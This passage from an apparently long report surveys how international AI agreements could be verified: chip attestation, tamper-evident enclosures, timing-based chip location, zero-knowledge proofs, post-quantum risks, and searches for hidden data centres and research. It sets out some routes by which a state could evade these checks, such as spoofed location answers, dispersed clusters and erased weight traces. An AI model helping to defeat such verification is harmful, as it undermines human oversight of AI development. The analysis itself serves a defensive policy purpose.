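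According to the workshop summary, current confidential computing is also not usually practical for large-scale training, or for inference with models whose weights take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte model would fill at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The verifier would need a valid attestation from every chip and some assurance that the chips were connected only to each other. Data passing between the chips would also need encryption, and any delay this caused could slow the whole model.

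### Protecting a chip from its owner

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. Under an international agreement, the prover would have the chips in its own buildings for years and could practise attacks on spare ones.

One response is to seal the equipment in an enclosure that prevents tampering or at least records it. Some enclosures could erase the secret key when someone opens them, so the chip could no longer sign anything and the prover would have to explain why. At the workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods that detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. For example, attaching a probe to a circuit can slightly change how it responds to electrical signals.

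Detecting tampering may be enough against a prover who wants to appear compliant, even if the enclosure can't keep a determined attacker out. But operators have legitimate reasons to open their equipment. If 5% of 100,000 chips needed repairs each year, operators would open about 14 enclosures a day, and the verifier would have to witness each repair or replace the seal.

Open hardware designs would help with a different problem, that the designer may have hidden something in the chip. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots discussed ways to develop open designs that outsiders could inspect more easily for vulnerabilities. The workshop participants also saw a use for open designs in sensors, since the prover could check that a sensor couldn't send out more data than agreed. However, a factory could still build something different from the published design, and changes to a chip's dopants are very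 hard to find. Open designs are therefore more useful for simple devices that inspectors can take apart than for AI chips with billions of transistors.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to rule out whole categories of programming mistakes. An engineer writes down a property, such as "this program never sends the weights over the network", then proves that it holds for every possible input. These proofs have traditionally required a lot of expert labour. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued at the workshop that cheaper formal verification could play a major role in eliminating flaws in both software and hardware. A proof covers only the property the engineer wrote down, so this one would not prevent a leak through the chip's power use or stop someone from reading the key directly from the silicon.

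### Finding a chip by timing its answers

A chip's signature can also help show where the chip is. The US government is interested in this because smugglers get around its export controls, which ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips were circulating on China's black market. Under an international agreement, a verifier could use the same method to check that declared chips had stayed in their declared data centres.

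GPS is not well suited to this. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and someone could fake them. The main alternative uses "landmark" servers, which are computers at known locations. A landmark server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

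d = v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives the chip's answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. An answer from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would take at least 19 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there.

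A slow answer is much less informative. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be as far as 3,000 km away, in southern China for example, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a busy network. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since the owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than the cable allows. A private radio link might be faster, because radio waves in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that speed instead, which raises the limit in the first case to 600 km and still rules out Hainan.

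The method works only if the answer comes from the right chip. If smugglers extracted the chip's key, they could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer in its place. Location checks therefore depend on the same key protection as other attestations. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports tracking, says that advanced chips already have the necessary attestation features and that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s.

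Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they can still reach each other. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This reveals less about the owner, but it shows only that the machines are together, not where they are.

### What CSET found about tracking chips

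In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, judged these methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They preferred a centralised system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious, over video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for inspection. Timed signals cost less than inspections alone and are easier to extend as the number of chips grows.

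In a CSET study, Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that a location system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also say that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was less cautious about cost, estimating that a software-only system would probably take less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

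Inspectors could have too many leads to follow up. Suppose the system covers a million chips, and 1% of them fail to respond in a given month because of faults, repairs or network trouble. Inspectors would have 10,000 cases to investigate, and a smuggled chip that someone had disconnected would look much like a broken one.

CSET suggests that the companies responsible for the chips could begin with whichever method they prefer. After a test period, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, could require the best one. A single body would track where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. An international agreement would need a similar arrangement, but with an operator acceptable to both sides.

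A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or help an intermediary with ties to China train a model. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. CSET's proposal of occasional checks with inspections is less ambitious, but it wouldn't identify remote users either. The verifier would still need logs, reruns or other evidence of what the chips were computing.

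### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tools

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced AI chips use a "chip security mechanism" to detect illegal diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are already feasible when the act becomes law.

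The mechanism could involve software, hardware or physical checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and timed signals as options. An attestation here is a statement by the company, which is much weaker than a signature from a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so inspections would have to be random or at very short notice.

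In November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also included the AI Overwatch Act, to which the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* later reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the measures to the final bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

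Nvidia's public position on tracking has been less clear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the relevant telemetry. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements. According to Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Even if the GPUs can collect the data, they may not be able to prevent an owner from falsifying the measurement.

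### Why China distrusts features inside chips

China has treated these features as a security threat. In 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the company's chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the accusation concerned the H20, and that the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely.

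Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill of that name, says the bill forbids such features. But the passage it quotes only rules out interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That would not necessarily stop a company from adding one voluntarily, or another law from requiring it.

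China would have reason to worry even if no current chip contained a kill switch. Many chips accept only updates that carry the manufacturer's signature, which keeps thieves and hackers from changing the software. But this also lets the manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, later add functions the owner doesn't want. Plan A in *AI 2040* would include kill switches in an agreement, though both sides would have to accept them.

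Using location checks to enforce US export controls could make attestation harder to use in an agreement with China, because China would have to trust the kind of feature that Washington had used to restrict its access to chips. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor quoted by Marketplace, warned that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim was to preserve American leadership in AI. The two sides might find it easier to agree on separate devices that both could inspect.

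### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a model produced a particular answer, even if nobody trusts the chip that ran it. The prover first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, as a hash does. After running the model, the prover converts the whole calculation into a very long list of equations. Software then produces a proof that the prover knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, including weights that match the commitment. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, and learns nothing else about the weights.

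Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The usual method of multiplying A and B takes a trillion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and check whether

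A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes 300 million multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer. If the verifier chooses each number in r from a billion possibilities, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. In this simple version, the verifier has to see the matrices. Many zero-knowledge systems use similar random checks, but on numbers the prover has hidden behind commitments.

The proof shows that a certain calculation gives a certain answer, but not that the customer received that answer. The verifier would need a network tap or the customer's copy of the answer to check this. The equations also usually have to use whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals. The prover would have to run a converted version of the model, or the parties would have to tolerate small differences between the original's results and the converted version's, which a cheater could exploit.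 The software that checks the proofs might also accept a false proof if it has a bug.

### How much the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes the verifier little computation, but producing one takes the prover far more than running the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving has historically been many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) slower than inference. Bing-Jyue Chen, from Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said at the workshop that his group and others had been closing this gap over the previous two years. The organisers think it increasingly plausible that provers will be able to prove leading models' inference in real time within the coming years.

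But a verifier may not need proofs in real time. As with recomputation, the prover could prove only the requests that the verifier later selects at random. The following table shows how much computing this would take for Cankaya's example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day. The slowdowns are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that all requests are the same size and that proofs run on the same kind of chip as the model.

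| Slowdown | Time to prove a 10-second answer | Cost of 300 proofs a day, as a share of the fleet's work | Cost of 30,000 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.8 hours | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 times | 11.6 days | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 times | 116 days | 1.8% | 176% |

Even 30,000 checks a day would be practical with a 1,000-fold slowdown. If the slowdown were a million-fold, 300 checks a day might still be practical, though each proof would take months unless the prover could divide it among many chips. Recomputation would take much less computing power, but it requires the prover's weights to enter the verification cluster. Proofs could therefore be worth the extra computation for the most secret models, or for settling disputes when a rerun gives an unexpected result.

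### Proving how much computing went into training

Zero-knowledge proofs might also help to verify limits on training. At the AViD workshop, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed how to prove the amount of computation that a developer had used to train a model. A common estimate for a standard language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

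A model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The prover would have to show that training started from random weights and that each step followed from the one before. It could then prove the total number of operations without revealing the data or the finished model. Because each step would have to follow exactly, a cheater could not exploit rounding tolerance, as attacks on proof-of-learning did.

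Even a perfect proof would leave some computing out. It would show that the declared steps were enough to produce the model, but the developer might have used much more computing on failed attempts and experiments, or used a larger secret model to write the training data. Rule-makers would have to decide whether this work counts towards the limit, and the verifier would need other evidence to find it.

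The computing time that proofs require is a bigger obstacle for training than for inference. If proving were 1,000 times slower than training, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same chips. The developer could prove only a random sample of steps, but as with replay, the sample could miss a single false step.

### Quantum computers and the life of a signature

Signatures and many proofs depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge most of today's signatures by solving the problems behind them. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that researchers believe would be hard even for quantum computers.

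On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that US AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the systems. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades.

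Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM helps two parties agree on an encryption key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum method for solving some of the underlying lattice problems. The method beats earlier ones only for keys far larger than those in use. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also describes the method as nowhere near practical, though the group expects others to improve it. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers.

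The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has also moved the federal transition deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NSA says its rules bind only national security systems, so a commercial data centre would not have to follow them.

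Attestation is especially exposed to quantum attacks because it relies on keys and circuits inside the chip. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the algorithms in such hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. If an agreement lasted ten years and its chips could sign only with an older algorithm, a prover who gained access to a suitable quantum computer could forge attestations for the rest of the agreement. The verifier might be unable to detect the forgeries without replacing the chips.

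Stern (2026) lists the approved replacements as ML-DSA for general signatures and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware, the basic software built into a device. LMS and XMSS depend on hashes instead of lattices, so they don't rely on the mathematics in Anthropic's papers. But each of their keys can safely sign only a limited number of messages, so they suit a manufacturer that issues occasional updates better than a chip that answers challenges all day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A chip could sign each attestation with two such schemes, so a forger would have to break both.

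Encrypted data has a different weakness, because an adversary can copy it now and decrypt it years later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already doing this. A prover who sent encrypted weights through a rival's equipment would have to consider how long the weights needed to stay secret. A model's weights may lose much of their value within a few years, but users' private data might stay sensitive for longer.

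The hashes in declarations and network taps appear to need less change, since Stern's list of approved algorithms includes the widely used SHA-384 and SHA-512. The effect on zero-knowledge proofs varies, because some systems rely on hashes and others on older public-key methods or lattices. After Anthropic's release, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for systems that compute on encrypted data to have alternative mathematical foundations, at least as a backup.

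The NSA also wants new systems to have enough spare processing power and memory to accept future algorithms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Designers of verification equipment may find this hard to do. The fixed circuits that Cankaya prefers for network taps, for example, could not be updated. The parties would have to plan to replace the devices, or accept some updatable software and agree on who may change it.

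## Evidence on undeclared data centres, chips and research

Reruns, power sensors, memory tests and attestations cannot detect a forbidden training run in an undeclared building, so the verifier also has to find hidden chips, usually without the prover's help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

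*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting secret training or data centres by what they require from the suspected state. Some, such as satellite images, need little or no access. Inspections need the state's permission, and methods such as a register of chip locations need rules about the hardware.

### Counting chips from the factory

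Scher argues for tracking chips instead of data centres, because verifiers may not be able to find every worrying data centre. New chips are easier to follow because their supply chain depends on a few companies: TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse to let chips go anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory they couldn't track. Once the system worked, the verifier would only need to search for chips made earlier.

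Even a small gap in the records can leave enough chips untraced to train a large model. If manufacturers have sold ten million AI chips and the verifier can trace 99% of them, 100,000 remain untraced. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), so the untraced chips could supply six clusters of that size.

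MIRI's 2025 draft agreement sets a much lower threshold. It would require monitoring of clusters with at least the computing power of about 16 H100s, and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The 100,000 missing chips could make 6,250 clusters of 16. If each H100 managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic speed for training, one such cluster would take about five years to reach that limit. All 100,000 chips working together would take about seven hours. Failing to detect one small cluster is therefore much less serious than failing to detect many that can work together.

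A missing chip may have been hidden, but it may also have broken, or its owner may have scrapped it, resold it or recorded it incorrectly. The verifier would need some way to confirm these explanations, perhaps by inspecting broken chips before the owner destroys them. Otherwise the owner could report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site.

Today's public records are much less complete than those in this example. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centres holding about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify the owners of much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times the number missing in the example. They treat this million as a rough upper limit on the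 size of a hidden cluster.

### Evidence from smuggling

Smuggling accounts for some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the higher figures allow for undetected smuggling.

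Trade records are better at revealing smuggling routes than totals. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $30,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 500 chips. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese tenders, investment plans, contracts and company documents. Fakti.bg reports that Reuters found computing projects worth about $3.2 billion that depended on Nvidia technology. Such documents can show who wants chips, but they don't confirm delivery.

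Smuggling might become harder under an agreement, because both countries' customs services would be expected to help stop it. But a government planning to cheat could organise the smuggling itself and build up a secret stock of chips before the agreement began. Location checks could show that a registered chip had stopped responding, but not where it was.

### Traces of the chip in a published model

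In November 2026, Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported that a model's weights can reveal which type of chip produced its starting values. He found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company is not allowed to export to China, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

Training begins with random weights, which software generates from a seed. The software divides this work among the GPU's processing units, and the number of units determines where each random value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from Depue, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were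 trained*, Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

Training changes most of the weights, but a few can stay unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. Depue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that matched these weights. He then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

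The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A physical B300, a type of Blackwell chip, reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights that Depue selected, bit for bit, and an H100 did not. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that, for the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Chance could not plausibly explain these matches.

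Depue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures every time. By itself, this shows only that the error rate is probably below about 12%, by the same calculation as for sampled requests. The method can't distinguish chips with the same layout. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* notes that the H100, H200 and H800 all leave the same trace, although US export rules have treated them differently.

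The developers might instead have used AMD's MI300X, which Depue showed can produce the same layouts if some of its units are switched off. He ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using other numerical evidence, and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

Independent confirmation is still limited. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, Depue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named them. In mid-November, his public code included data for five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Moonshot's case has some separate support. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had already said, citing US intelligence, that the company used banned chips.

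Even if Depue is right, his method identifies only the chips that generated the starting weights. The developers could have trained on other chips. They could also have rented Blackwell chips abroad, which does not necessarily break US rules. Depue's estimate that the five largest training runs took about 12,000 Blackwell chips assumes that all the training used the same type of chip that generated the starting weights.

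If a model's weights contained traces of a chip that the prover had not declared, the verifier would have good reason to investigate. However, the verifier needs access to the weights, which leading companies often keep secret. A prover who knows about the method could also evade it by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or overwriting the values that survive training.

### Looking for the building

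Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI data centre needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the host state's permission. The following table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how satellite imagery becomes less useful for smaller sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
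|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on buildings this small (about 2,000 m²) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip limit relies on this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A program that searched five million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would also leave inspectors with 5,000 false alarms to rule out.

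Satellite images also give only a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI estimates power use partly by counting fans on cooling equipment, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Analysts also need to know where to look, and some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats images as an independent check on existing lists, which vary in accuracy.

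Infrared images could show a data centre's waste heat, but an operator could build underground or beside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state might put a data centre on the seabed, where heat would be harder to detect. They consider this less likely than a site underground or disguised as industry on land, because large training runs need frequent repairs. The Llama 3 cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Building an underwater site would also require specialised ships, whose movements other countries can track.

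Electricity records are another source of evidence, if the utility or government is willing to share them. Heavy power use at night distinguishes data centres from offices, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW, roughly 0.01% of China's average electricity use. Scher doubts that power use would reliably reveal secret data centres, especially as chips become more efficient. A cheater could also generate electricity on site to keep it out of the utility's records, though the power plant or fuel deliveries might be visible.

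Koopmanschap and Barten think that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They say that if someone does try, the verifier cannot completely rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000, although the larger one would be hard to hide.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Images and power records usually identify suspicious sites, which someone then has to visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that a prover could also hide chips at a declared data centre, in an area that supposedly contains none or in a secret room. Inspectors could look for such hiding places by comparing the building with its plans. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that supply data centres, since these facilities need many specialised parts besides AI chips.

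Inspectors need the right to arrive at short notice, because small clusters are easy to move. A crew might load a single rack onto a truck overnight. Moving 100,000 chips would take much longer and be far more conspicuous, so inspections, like satellites, are better suited to large sites.

In principle, whistleblowers could reveal sites of any size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's June 2026 paper, suggests anonymous reporting channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One precedent is a US programme for reporting financial misconduct, which offers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

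Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance would take about 17 months to reach 50%, and a three-month training run could be finished long before then. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 2% a year and would take about 35 years to reach 50%. The true rate is unknown, and a government could lower it by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families.

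The verifier could also interview researchers and officials. Scher suggests that officials from the researcher's own country might oversee these interviews to prevent abuse, but their oversight could make people less willing to talk. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether someone is telling the truth, though he thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further.

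Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's cooperation. They might intercept communications, recruit informants, or look for payments for chip rentals and salaries. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. But a state may be reluctant to share what it learns because the evidence could expose its source. That reluctance makes it harder to convince other countries that a violation took place.

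### Training spread over many sites

A cheater might spread training over many smaller clusters instead of building one large data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that this makes hidden computing harder to find. For example, they could divide 100,000 chips among 100 sites with 1,000 each. At roughly 1 to 1.5 MW, each site would be well below the size that satellites can reliably recognise.

The sites would have to exchange model updates. An ordinary business internet connection could carry one full update a day for a trillion-parameter model. Updates every minute would require about 130 gigabits per second at each site, and the traffic would be much more noticeable. The danger therefore depends on how rarely the sites can communicate without making training too inefficient.

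Using more sites also gives the verifier more chances to find one. If each of the 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery in a year, the verifier would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. But that site might hold only 1% of the chips, and the government could blame a rogue company. The discovery would be much more valuable if inspectors could use records or network connections at the site to find the others.

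### Checking limits on research

The number of chips a cheater needs also depends on how efficient the algorithms are. If researchers halved the computing required for a given ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 3,000 in five years. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict some AI research as well as computing, and Scher suggests that the banned research might include methods for training across distant sites. In his 2026 paper, he considers how governments could verify such restrictions but doesn't decide exactly what the restrictions should prohibit.

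Research can leave far smaller physical traces than training a leading model. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half the size at which clusters would be monitored under MIRI's draft. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

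But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If inspectors review the code for all training on monitored clusters, a secret project can't use those clusters to scale up a new method without risking exposure. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it would not detect a project that had enough hidden chips of its own.

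The paper lists 28 measures, of which eight target secret projects and 12 target organisations that the authorities already know about. Such an organisation might have to register its research plans and accept full-time auditors. AI systems could screen its code and experiment logs, and show inspectors only what looked like a violation. The inspectors would still need to be sure that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI systems.

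Inspectors could also test an organisation's models for improvements that its declared work does not explain. Researchers cannot yet predict precisely how much a change in computing, data or algorithms will improve a model, so an unexpected gain would justify further questions but not prove a violation.

Monitoring researchers may be more practical than finding every small cluster. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute significantly to frontier AI. If 20,000 of them were interviewed once a year and each interviewer conducted 200 interviews a year, 100 interviewers would be enough. He also expects criminal penalties to discourage most of this research, reducing the total effort to perhaps 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

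This approach will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project might then need only a capable model, enough chips to run it and a few people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for research restrictions too. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures to suppress legitimate research or monitor political opponents. Whistleblower channels pose little of this risk, but software that monitors researchers' devices would need much stricter safeguards.

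## Records and audits of what the computing is used for

A verifier who has found every chip and confirmed that all the declared work ran as described still has to decide whether the rules allowed it. For a rule that lists approved models, comparing hashes is enough. A rule against research that makes models more capable is much harder to apply. If a company uses 1,000 chips for a week to test a new way of training a model to follow instructions, the result might be a safer model, a more capable one, or both. Rerunning the work would confirm what the chips did, but not which kind of research it was.

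Many proposals for "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI, depend on this distinction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to other uses and publish audited figures to show they have done so. They released it in November through the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*.

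### From the log to the audit

The first of the proposal's four steps is a database of all the computing a company uses, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Its entries are of four types: research and development (R&D), inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Each entry lists the user, the type of chip, the time and, depending on the work, the model, the code or the data. If an AI agent launched an experiment, the entry also identifies that agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work. The company also stores transcripts of conversations, except those of customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data.

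Next, the company classifies the work and adds it up. It has to convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the conversion rate affects the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 100,000 newer chips doing research. If each newer chip counts as three H100s, research takes up 75% of the computing, but if it counts as two, the share is 67%. AI systems and people then decide which work counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle.

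In the third step, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The following table gives Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example of a disclosure and a second version in which the company has moved computing away from capabilities research. The second version comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog edition of the proposal.

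| Use of computing | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total for capabilities, including the customer work that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

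### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use "non-capabilities" computing to greatly increase capabilities.

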